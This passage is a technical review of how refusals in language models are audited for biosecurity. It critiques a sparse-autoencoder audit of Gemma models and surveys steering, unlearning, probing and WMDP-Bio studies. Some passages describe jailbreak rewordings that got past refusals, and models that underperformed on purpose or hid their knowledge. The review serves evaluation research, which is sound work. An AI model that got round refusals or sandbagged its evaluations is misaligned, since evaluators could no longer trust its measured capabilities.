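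DeLeeuw suggests that the "refusal" features may detect biology rather than refusal. That is possible, but because all 300 prompts concern biology, a feature that responds to explanatory prose, or to any answer by an assistant, would produce the same counts. Prompts about history or cooking would help distinguish these explanations.

### Gemma 4's two values of D

DeLeeuw ran the 75 prompts on Gemma 4 with responses limited to 150 tokens. The 59 compliant responses had a mean D of 0.896 and the 16 refusals had a mean of 0.249, with no overlap between the groups. DeLeeuw calls this the cleanest indication that D can distinguish compliance from refusal inside the model.

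The standard deviations suggest a different explanation. They are 0.001 for the compliant responses and 0.004 for the refusals, so D was practically identical for every response with the same label. The standard deviation for Gemma 2's benign responses was 0.190, although DeLeeuw calculated that with a different calibration. It would be surprising if compliance had caused 59 responses, on different biological topics and in four framings, to produce almost exactly the same mixture of internal activity.

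D compares the internal activity f with the activity that the label predicts. If f is the same for every response, D can still take two values, one for each label. To see this, assume that a refusal predicts activity only in the refusal category and compliance only in the biology category, and give every response the same invented shares:

f = (0.07, 0.43, 0.50, 0, 0)

The order is biology, hazard, refusal, hedging and deception, and the length of f is about 0.663. Then

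D for every refusal = 1 − 0.50/0.663 ≈ 0.25

D for every compliant response = 1 − 0.07/0.663 ≈ 0.89

These are very close to DeLeeuw's means, even though the internal activity doesn't vary. The whole gap comes from the judges' labels. Many other fixed values of f would also work, and so would a different T, as long as it predicts different activity for the two labels.

The published numbers don't prove that this happened, because Gemma 4 might have one extremely consistent pattern of activity for compliance and another for refusal. DeLeeuw could check by swapping the labels and recalculating D from the same activations. If the scores swap too, the labels determine them. Until someone does this, the gap is not evidence that D detects anything inside Gemma 4, and it doesn't support DeLeeuw's statement that the separation is "real activation-space structure".

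The way he trained the Gemma 4 autoencoder makes the flat explanation more plausible. He had about 5,000 documents, nearly all of them from a collection of benign biology, and trained for about 35 minutes on a rented graphics processor. The training minimised

L = L_recon + 0.04 L_sparsity + 0.1 L_contrastive

The first two terms serve the usual aims of a sparse autoencoder, accurate reconstruction and few active features. The contrastive term was meant to make the network represent each risk tier differently. According to DeLeeuw, this term "collapsed" about halfway through training because 22 prompts were too few for the network to learn the difference. He calls those prompts a "hazard corpus" in one sentence, but in another he says they come from the benign and dual-use tiers of his own test set. If the second description is right, the autoencoder had little or no hazard-adjacent text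 to learn from, and it was trained on some of the prompts he later used to evaluate it.

The paper is also unclear about what went wrong. Its limitations section says that the contrastive loss "barely moved", but a contrastive loss near zero can mean that a network separates its training examples very well, perhaps by memorising them, so the loss alone doesn't show what went wrong. DeLeeuw says that this autoencoder reconstructs Gemma 4's activations well but that nobody has validated it as a hazard detector. One of the two autoencoders he trained for Gemma 2 had a similar problem. It reconstructed activations extremely well but didn't separate the tiers, and he advises against using it for refusal depth.

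Even if this autoencoder gave a flat result, Gemma 4 could still have a harm signal at that layer. *gate-gemma-4-e2b-it-l17*, from elrashid's master's thesis in progress, describes a classifier trained on the features of another sparse autoencoder at layer 17 of the same model. The classifier estimates from the prompt alone whether a request is harmful, with an AUROC of 0.993 on familiar kinds of data and 0.862 on unfamiliar ones. It covers harmful prompts in general, so it doesn't show that the layer distinguishes hazardous from harmless biology, but a better autoencoder might well find a signal there that DeLeeuw's missed.

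### A difference that the labels can't explain

The Gemma 2 results are better evidence that D can reflect internal activity. With explicit prompts, the benign and dual-use tiers had similar labels. Gemma 2 refused 16% of benign prompts and 24% of dual-use prompts, and complied with the rest. But the mean D was 0.473 for the benign tier and 0.675 for the dual-use tier.

Suppose D depended only on the label. The 8-point difference in refusals would then have to account for the whole difference in D:

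0.675 − 0.473 = 0.08 × (D for refusals − D for compliance)

The two kinds of response would need D values about 2.5 apart, which is impossible because D always lies between 0 and 2. So unless the judges' votes were much more mixed in one tier than the final labels indicate, Gemma 2's internal activity must have differed between benign and dual-use biology.

This is the strongest internal result in the audit, but the difference isn't specific to hazard. Between the dual-use and hazard-adjacent tiers, refusals rose from 24% to 67% while mean D rose by only 0.039. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence intervals for mean D in those two tiers overlapped almost entirely (0.612–0.697 and 0.619–0.715). D seems to separate ordinary biology from sensitive biology without ranking sensitive topics by danger. Features for technical or policy vocabulary could produce that pattern, and DeLeeuw found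 many such features in his catalogue.

Feature selection may also exaggerate the difference. DeLeeuw chose features because they were more active on high-tier than on low-tier samples, and with about 16,000 to choose from, some will differ by chance. If the samples were as small as his benign and hazard-adjacent sets, the most extreme of 16,000 features unrelated to tier would have a Cohen's d of roughly 1.2, assuming the features are independent and their random variation is normal. Testing the chosen features on new prompts guards against this selection effect, which is a reason to give the explicit prompts more weight than the original 75.

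DeLeeuw also breaks down D by framing for the explicit hazard-adjacent prompts. Educational requests had the highest mean, 0.733, and obfuscated ones the lowest, 0.698. He attributes the high value to partial compliance with educational requests, but the judges labelled every response in this tier as either full compliance or refusal. If D varied about as much as it did among the original hazard-adjacent prompts, the 0.035 difference is about one standard error for groups of this size, so chance could account for it.

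In another experiment, DeLeeuw replaced the hand-made catalogue with weights that a program learned from the 75 original responses. The learned version put the three tiers in the expected order, with mean D values of 0.666, 0.682 and 0.740, but a random ordering would be right one time in six. It separated benign from hazard-adjacent prompts by only 0.074, compared with 0.282 for the catalogue, and DeLeeuw tested it on the same responses the program had learned from.

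### Calibration, labels and review

For the original 75 prompts, DeLeeuw reports that D was much higher for hazard-adjacent prompts than for benign ones (Cohen's d = 1.29, p = 0.0001). When he fitted T to differently framed prompts, d was −0.967, so benign prompts had clearly higher D than hazard-adjacent ones. The p-value doesn't account for this reversal because it is calculated with T held fixed. Since the direction of the difference depends on the calibration, an auditor can't use D to determine which of two refusals is deeper.

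The first result probably also depends on the 29 faulty labels, nearly two-fifths of the total. The figure of 1.29 should therefore carry very little weight until DeLeeuw recalculates it with the corrected labels.

The refusal counts for Gemma 4 are also inconsistent. The run with the 0.647 gap contains 16 refusals, but elsewhere in the paper Gemma 4 refuses 65 of the 75 prompts with its chat template and none without it. Random sampling can't plausibly explain the difference between 16 and 65. The 150-token limit could explain it only if most of the refusals began very late in the response. DeLeeuw doesn't say whether this run used the chat template, so it isn't clear which of the model's two very different behaviours the D scores describe.

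He states that he checked every figure against the pipeline's output files, so the inconsistencies may come from comparing runs with different settings rather than from copying errors. He built the whole system in a weekend, mostly on a laptop graphics card with 4 GB of memory, and used Claude models to automate overnight runs and edit the paper. He acknowledges many of the weaknesses, including the calibration, the unvalidated features and the small psilocybin groups, and describes the D values for the first experiment as a demonstration of the pipeline.

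Judges at the hackathon reviewed the project. DeLeeuw says that the current version integrates or addresses their concerns, but that the review was not equivalent to peer review at a journal. CyberBio26's *Program*, from a 2026 meeting on security and biology, reports that the hackathon drew more than 85 submissions and 220 reviews, or between two and three reviews per project. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* that the judges score novelty, impact and clarity as well as rigour.

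No replication seems to have been published yet. The code, the autoencoders and the benign and dual-use prompts are public, so other researchers could repeat much of the work. They would have to sign a declaration of intended use to get the hazard-adjacent prompts.

### Changing the features

DeLeeuw also intervened on Gemma 2's internal features for all 75 original prompts and measured how far the model's internal state moved. The largest shift, 1.139, came on a benign role-play prompt about taxonomic classification, which Gemma 2 complied with both before and after the intervention.

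The *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* describes the refusal circuit as "fully active" during this response. A circuit here means a set of features that work together to produce some behaviour. But if a model complies while its refusal circuit is fully active, and still complies after a large change to its internal state, there is little reason to think the circuit controls refusal on this prompt.

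The original prompts were also a poor choice for the experiment. Gemma 2 refused none of them, so suppressing a refusal feature could not have removed a refusal. Strengthening one could have produced a refusal, but the dashboard's main result is an internal shift with no change in behaviour. The 67 explicit hazard-adjacent requests that Gemma 2 did refuse would have suited the experiment much better.

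According to the dashboard, 60 of the 75 prompts have a "Named Circuit", including 20 of the 23 benign prompts (87%) and 16 of the 22 hazard-adjacent ones (73%). DeLeeuw concludes that the circuit detects biology more reliably than hazard, but the difference between these rates is small enough to be chance. The counts show that the circuit isn't specific to hazard, though they give no evidence that it causes Gemma 2 to refuse.

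## Reading a feature and showing that it causes a refusal

DeLeeuw's audit treats some of Gemma 2's features as signs of hazard and others as signs of refusal. An auditor who uses features this way needs evidence for three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| The feature correlates with hazardous text | Higher activity on hazardous prompts than on harmless ones, in prompts that played no part in choosing the feature | The difference arose by chance |
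| The feature represents hazard | Activity that follows the hazard when topic and wording stay the same | The feature represents biology, alarming words or a style of prompt |
| The feature causes the refusal | Refusals that disappear when the auditor suppresses the feature, but not after comparable changes elsewhere | The change damaged the model or removed something else |

A feature can cause refusals without representing hazard. System B reacts to an alarming word, so suppressing a feature for that word would remove the refusal. A refusal is internally backed only if the state that causes it also represents the request as harmful.

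Correlation is the easiest claim to test, but a random split of the examples can still mislead. In a 48-hour hackathon project on protein-design models, a team trained probes to tell virulent proteins from benign ones, holding out 55 of their 275 proteins for testing. With a random split, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.877. But a probe can do well on such a split by recognising a protein family it saw in training. When the team put similar proteins on the same side of the split, the AUROC fell to 0.817 ± 0.10, and probes on an earlier layer did little better than guessing.

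That best probe used sparse autoencoder features. It beat a probe on the same layer's raw activations by 0.054, well within the margin of error, and probes on raw activations did better at most other layers. In an audit of refusals, the equivalent of a protein family is a pathogen or a prompt template, so all prompts that share one should be on the same side of the split.

### Harm features and refusal features

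Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested causes as well as correlations in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they searched for features that were roughly aligned with the model's refusal direction and strongly affected the first word of the response. They called the features that turned up in all seven categories refusal features, and the rest, which were specific to certain categories, harm features.

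They then suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the markers after the user's message. As a control, they suppressed 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Model | Fall in refusal-feature activity, harm features suppressed | Fall in refusal-feature activity, random features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% |

The harm features evidently influence the refusal features, but random features are only a limited control. Yeo and colleagues chose both the harm and refusal features because they lie close to the refusal direction. Each layer of a model adds to the same list of numbers, so suppressing features near that direction in one layer reduces activity along it in later layers, whatever those features represent. Most random features don't lie along the refusal direction, so a fairer control would use features that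 are equally close to it but have no association with harm.

The researchers also suppressed features by multiplying their activity by a negative number. This pushes the model into an opposite state instead of just removing the feature, so the result doesn't quite show what the model would have done without it. In Llama, suppressing the harm features halved the activity of the refusal features but rarely stopped the model from refusing. Either the remaining activity was enough to cause refusal, or the refusals also had another cause.

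The name "harm features" may also be inaccurate. A feature that appears only for requests about drugs may represent drugs rather than harm. The researchers didn't include harmless requests about the same subjects, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that recognises harm from one that reacts to a sensitive topic.

Yeo and colleagues also compared blunt harmful requests, which the models refused, with innocent-sounding versions that got past the models' refusals. In Llama, the disguise reduced refusal-feature activity by 40% but harm-feature activity by only 10%. In Gemma the reductions were 73% and 49%. The Llama result resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact.

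### Causes without an obvious meaning

Several of the same researchers then looked for every feature that a refusal depends on. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used the same two models and 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they searched for a small set of features whose removal made the model comply. This time they removed features by setting them to zero. They found such a set for 70% of the prompts with Llama and 33% with Gemma. When they removed the same number of randomly chosen active features, Llama complied with none of the prompts and Gemma with five, which is strong evidence that the chosen features help to cause refusals.

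What these features represent is much less clear. Across all the prompts, there were 110 in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. According to the descriptions on Neuronpedia, some concern harm and violence, but most concern programming or punctuation. The researchers also assigned Llama's features to categories of harm according to which prompts activated them. Three people then labelled a sample of the features from their descriptions and the passages that activated them most. These labels matched the assigned categories only 13.42% of the time.

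The descriptions may be inaccurate, since a language model wrote them after seeing a few examples of each feature's activity. Alternatively, the features may carry grammatical information that the model needs in order to refuse. In either case, an auditor who picked features by their descriptions would have missed most of the ones that mattered.

Many of the features that Prakash and colleagues identified were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed necessary. When the team removed only the active features, the number of prompts that Llama answered fell from about 600 to 372, and the number that Gemma answered fell from about 280 to 103. The researchers conclude that the inactive features are backups, which switch on when others are removed. If so, a test that suppresses one feature at a time can miss a real cause.

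The backups are unlikely to be a second form of harm recognition, though. In Llama, 74% of them became active on special tokens, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so nothing in the user's request can affect the activations at that marker. A feature active there may influence whether the model refuses, but it can't represent the request as harmful. Yeo and colleagues excluded the same marker from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

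The backups in Gemma have some connection with refusal. When the team amplified them and asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma's reply described it as "a serious and potentially harmful practice". With more amplification, Gemma refused to answer and described meditation as illegal. Arditi and colleagues obtained a similar reply about yoga.

### The cost of amplifying a refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer by amplifying a refusal feature. They listed the features active while the model refused a single dangerous request, amplified the candidates, and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. The table gives results for two strengths of amplification. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics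 problems.

| Refusal feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Difference, in points | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 52.3 | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Amplified | 90.7% | 40.6% | 50.0 | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Amplified more | 96.0% | 68.4% | 27.7 | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The difference column is Youden's J in percentage points. It didn't improve, so the feature made Phi-3 Mini more likely to refuse without making it better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. A system prompt that told the model to consider safety produced a similar difference (69.5% against 18.1%) and barely changed the test scores.

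O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers, so refusals did not cause the drop in test scores. To see whether a refusal feature was especially damaging, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, and the scores fell by at least as much. At one point the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from amplifying a feature, not from refusal in particular. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) addresses how to predict such damage before changing the model.

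The same method gave a more encouraging result in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while refusals of safe prompts from the same collection rose from 3.1% to 11.9%. The gap between the two rates widened by about 11 points, but the MMLU score fell by nearly nine points.

These side effects give auditors a reason to be careful about claiming that a feature causes refusals. A model that has lost half its ability at mathematics may also start or stop refusing for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. Amplification also shows only that a feature can produce refusals, not that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it.

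### Suppressing biology features

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tried to use these methods to remove biosecurity-related knowledge from two Gemma models, including Gemma 2 2B-IT, which DeLeeuw later audited. It used only the WMDP biosecurity questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four choices. For the older Gemma model, that left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

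One of their features was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The model answered a question on that subject correctly with a probability above 0.99, and setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The model switched to a wrong answer, also with a probability above 0.99, only when they forced the feature to a strongly negative value.

The feature had been active on the correct answer, but the model evidently didn't need it to answer correctly. The large negative value had an effect because it put the model into a state it would not normally be in. A model that had lost the knowledge would more likely have guessed among the four choices than settled firmly on one wrong answer. Farrell and colleagues point out that the original knowledge stays in the model's weights, the settings that training produces.

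They also checked whether the particular features mattered. Whenever a biology feature was active, they pushed the model along the direction of a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma 2, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to the model's handling of ordinary text. In the older Gemma model, random directions worked just as well as those of the biology features. The biology features there may have served only to detect the topic, after which any large disturbance could spoil the answer. This control is easy to run, but none of the refusal studies described above used it.

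Farrell and colleagues suppressed 10 to 20 features together. This removed about as much of Gemma 2's performance on the questions as an established fine-tuning method did, but it did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have since turned the experiment into a standard test for sparse autoencoders. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a version of the method, as its title indicates. Google DeepMind, however, cited the 2024 result among its reasons for losing confidence in sparse autoencoders.

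### How reliable are sparse autoencoders?

All these studies depend on a sparse autoencoder to identify features, but nothing in its training guarantees that those features match concepts the model uses. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that autoencoders trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. An auditor who finds a hazard feature with one autoencoder may therefore not find it with another.

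Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much rarer than others, three types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. This is a particular problem for biosecurity, because hazardous biology is rare in ordinary text.

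The same team then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, at the layer DeLeeuw used. Versions in which part of the network stayed random or nearly random did almost as well as the fully trained ones.

| Standard test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or models can interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
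| How precisely features can edit the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions could still capture some meaning. In one of them, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the starting direction (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6), so training could move the features a fair way towards real concepts. Even so, the results show that good scores on the usual tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. DeLeeuw's autoencoder for Gemma 4 was trained on less data, about 5,000 documents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens for each of theirs.

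An alternative is to train a simple probe on the activations, without an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks. They expected autoencoder features to help when examples were scarce, unbalanced, wrongly labelled or different from the training data. Features sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement in any of these conditions. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method to compare against.

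Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most relevant comparison here, because they used both simple probes and autoencoder features on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent. Their test prompts included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The probes were nearly perfect, even on types of disguise that weren't in their training data. A single feature couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new types. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

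These probes did far better on unfamiliar data than the ones in *False Sense of Security*. A likely reason is that the Google DeepMind team removed superficial differences between the harmful and harmless prompts before training, and included misleading examples of both kinds. They found some of those differences with a sparse autoencoder, and they count this as the autoencoder's one success in the project.

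Yeo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Smith and colleagues because the two teams were detecting different things. In Yeo and colleagues' test, refusal features beat simple probes on disguised harmful requests (0.85 against 0.52 in Gemma). The models had answered these requests, and the test counted it as correct to class them with the harmless ones, so a probe that detected the harm would have scored worse. Smith and colleagues labelled a request harmful whether or not the model refused it. Together, the results suggest that refusal features are good at tracking whether a model will refuse, and simple probes are better at tracking whether the request is harmful.

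Sam Marks, who uses sparse autoencoders to audit models, replied that such comparisons aren't a fair test. Even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a simple probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what it should detect. He thinks features are most useful when nobody has such examples. A person can then read the features' descriptions and switch off those that shouldn't influence a decision, such as gender in a model that guesses occupations. Another participant argued that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from a benchmark's, so a feature could represent the model's concept faithfully and still score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels.

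Smith and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring a model and suggesting hypotheses. But they consider the size of the gap a bad sign, because an autoencoder that had captured the right concept should have come close.

Audits of refusal can reasonably use both probes and autoencoders. A simple probe or direction is the better first choice for measuring harm recognition, because people can write labelled examples of hazardous and harmless requests. An autoencoder could help find triggers that nobody thought to label, such as a form of punctuation. The auditor still has to test what a candidate feature represents and what it causes, whichever method found it.

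### A test for an internally backed refusal

A sound test would run the model on explicit requests, with its normal chat markers and without the provider's filter. It would need several groups of prompts, which biosecurity experts would have to write and, where necessary, keep private.

| Prompts | Expected activity of a hazard feature | Explanation that the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology in technical language | High | None, this is the basic case |
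| Harmless biology with the same vocabulary | Low | The feature responds to topic or alarming words |
| Hazardous biology in plain language | High | The feature needs particular words |
| Hazards outside biology, such as fraud | High for general harm, low for biological hazard | The feature covers more than biology |
| Taboo but harmless subjects, such as drug law | Low | The feature responds to taboo or illegality |

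The auditor would choose features using some of the topics and test them on the others. To estimate how well a feature could do by chance, they would shuffle the labels "hazardous" and "harmless" at random and repeat the whole search, perhaps 1,000 times. A real hazard feature should do better on the new topics than nearly all the features chosen in the shuffled searches.

The next step is to suppress the feature while the model reads a hazardous request. The best value to set is probably the feature's usual level on the matching harmless prompts, rather than zero or a negative number. This keeps the model close to a state that occurs naturally. It also comes closest to testing whether the model would have refused without recognising the harm, which is the question that defines internal backing.

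For comparison, the auditor would suppress random features with similar activity, and also features that lie equally close to the refusal direction but don't respond to hazard. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of hazardous biology requests. Suppressing the hazard feature reduces this to 30%, and suppressing the comparison features reduces it to 87%. The effect that belongs to the hazard feature is then

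(90 − 30) − (90 − 87) = 57 percentage points

Suppressing the feature should remove refusals of hazardous biology requests and leave unrelated behavior mostly unchanged. For instance, the model should still decline questions that lack necessary information, and its scores on unrelated tests should hardly change. If refusals of fraud requests disappear too, the feature probably represents harm in general, and the biology refusals would still rest on the model's own recognition of hazard. If every kind of refusal disappears, the auditor has more likely found something that controls refusal in general, like the single direction that Arditi and colleagues described.

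The auditor can run the experiment without letting the model write hazardous answers. Yeo and colleagues measured the probability that a response would begin with "I", and an auditor could stop each response after a few words. That would miss refusals that come later but make the experiment much safer.

If suppressing one feature doesn't change the refusal, the result is harder to interpret, because other features may take over its role. The auditor could suppress several candidate features together, as Prakash and colleagues did, but each added feature increases the risk of damaging the model's other abilities.

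Finally, the auditor should try the whole procedure on models whose true state is already known. To build system B, a developer could train a model to refuse whenever a particular harmless word appears, and include that word equally often in hazardous and harmless requests. It is harder to be sure that a model is system C, because a model trained to refuse hazardous requests may learn a long list of triggers instead of learning to recognize hazard. The developer could balance the vocabulary during training and test the model on new wording. If auditors could correctly identify each model without being told which was which, developers would have good reason to trust their verdict on an ordinary model.

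### What the test would find in the four systems

In system A, the auditor has to remove the filter and test the model behind it, which might behave like B, C or D, or might not refuse at all.

In system B, a feature for the alarming word may well pass the correlation test if hazardous prompts use the word more often, but it fails once the vocabulary is balanced between hazardous and harmless prompts. Suppressing the feature removes refusals of both kinds of request. The feature therefore causes the refusals, but they aren't internally backed.

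In system C, the feature is active on hazardous requests however the user words them. Suppressing it removes the refusals of those requests and leaves other refusals in place.

System D gives the same results as C at every step, because its refusals have the same cause. The two would differ only if the auditor let them keep writing once they no longer refused. C would then give useful help, while D would give a vague or wrong answer.

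## Refusing to help and being unable to help

System D differs from system C only in being unable to help. Models that comply can also be able or unable to help, so there are four combinations:

| | Able to help | Unable to help |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Withholds a correct answer | Declines a question it would have got wrong |
| Complies | Gives a correct answer | Gives a wrong or useless answer |

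In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that a model refused questions it could answer. They adjusted one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question until Yi-34B, an open chat model, refused both. An automated search soon found wording that overcame the refusals and got the model to answer correctly.

Evaluators can easily overlook a model that complies but is unable to help. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text with most material related to biological weapons removed. The models had no refusal training and did about as well as guessing on fill-in questions about the subject. If someone asked one of them for a hazardous protocol, it would probably write something fluent but wrong. By contrast, Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B almost never refuses multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and in *Deep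 Ignorance* it answered 72% of such questions correctly.

A developer could train one of the filtered models to refuse, producing a model that both refuses and is unable to help. Some small models may already be like this. Llama 3.2 1B refused 91% of the hazard-adjacent prompts in DeLeeuw's audit, but DeLeeuw didn't test whether it could have answered them.

A benchmark that counts only refusals gives a model credit for withholding knowledge it doesn't have, and it treats a useless answer as a dangerous one. *RefusalBench* would class a fluent but wrong protocol as full compliance, because Weidener and colleagues didn't grade how useful the answers were. In one experiment on general harms, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had a language model grade separately whether each response was a refusal, how correct it was and how specific it was. That approach is better, but a grader without expertise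 in biology could mistake a plausible answer for a correct one.

### What a low score can mean

Researchers usually measure ability by asking questions with known answers. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, but refusal, deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation can also lower it.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. It should score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. If it refuses half of the questions and the tester marks refusals as wrong, its score falls to 35%. Leaving out the refused questions returns the score to 70%, but only if the model refuses the questions it can answer at the same rate as the ones it would guess.

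Testers can avoid most refusals by not letting the model write an answer. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. But the model may still withhold what it knows. In the quiz by Goel and colleagues, a statement of harmful intent was enough to lower Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy to about chance.

That quiz is also an example of underperformance, in which a model gives wrong answers when it could give right ones. A score far below chance can reveal this, because a model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so consistently. But a model that chose enough wrong answers to score about 25% would look like one that didn't know the answers.

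Further training can sometimes expose hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, taught a model invented birthdays until it got 98% of them right. They then trained it to hide some of the dates, and its accuracy on those fell to 35%. When they retrained it on part of the hidden set, its accuracy on the rest quickly rose to 83%. They caution that models may hide knowledge differently outside this artificial setup. The method also depends on the model responding normally to training, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines whether models can learn to resist training.

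Weak elicitation is probably a more common problem. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested models trained with other methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Showing the models five worked examples or rephrasing the questions could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 10% in those cases. Guessing gives 25% on a four-choice test, so on such a test the models must have been failing for some reason other than ignorance, perhaps because they didn't give usable answers.

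A tester can also use a version of the model without refusal training. The pretrained version is the simplest choice, but it may follow instructions poorly and so seem less capable than the finished product. A version the developer has fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse is a better comparison, though outsiders rarely have access to one. With open-weight models, testers can instead train the model further on the subject and see how well it does. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, OpenAI did extensive tests of this kind on its gpt-oss models in 2025 but did not report how much training it used.

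### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

Many of these studies measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biosecurity part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Publishing questions about how to make a weapon would be dangerous, so the benchmark covers knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Experts wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The whole benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop.

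The team withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team tried to remove the relevant knowledge. This is some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy. But the withheld questions came from the same project and had the same format, so flaws in that format could affect both sets equally.

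Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They are right about high scores, but their claim about low scores holds only if nothing is suppressing the model's knowledge.

High scores have another problem. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on WMDP-Bio. If testers assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, they can estimate the share it knows:

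share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, or 28% after the standard correction for guessing, although the rule involves no biology. This shortcut also complicates the search for underperformance, because a model that avoided the longest answer and chose at random among the other three would score about 18% (0.54/3), well below the 25% expected by chance, without any knowledge of biology.

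The researchers also gave three models the answer choices without the questions. The models still scored 50–55%, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. Llama 3.3 did best, and it is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the training data cutoff Meta reports is earlier than the benchmark's publication. The researchers removed the 405 questions and called the other 868 "robust". This probably also removed some questions that test real knowledge, because a model that knows virology can sometimes pick out the only true statement among four.

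Their fill-in version removes the choices altogether. The software calculates how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable one:

score of an answer = (sum of the log probabilities of its tokens) / (number of tokens)

The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the choices, such as those with the answer "all of the above". The other 1,076 are much harder in this format. Llama 3.1 8B drops from 72% to 46%, and Gemma 3 4B from 61% to 36%. Shortcuts are unlikely to account for that much of their multiple-choice performance. A model may have learned the right answer but assign a higher probability to a different wording, so the fill-in version probably underestimates knowledge, while the multiple-choice version overestimates it.

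### Models that never read the text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether leaving a subject out of a model's training data prevents the model from learning it. They trained models of identical design, with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra scientific and instruction-like material.

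They used two filters. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the last stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the last stage, it passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which returned many of them to the training data based on their content, so only 5.0% of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

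In a test collection where about a third of the documents concerned the targeted subject, the term list flagged 98% of those documents, but more than half of everything it flagged was about something else. Its terms include "memory B cells" and "coronaviruses", so filtering also removed much ordinary biomedical text from the models' training data.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
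|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| Fill-in version | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general academic subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

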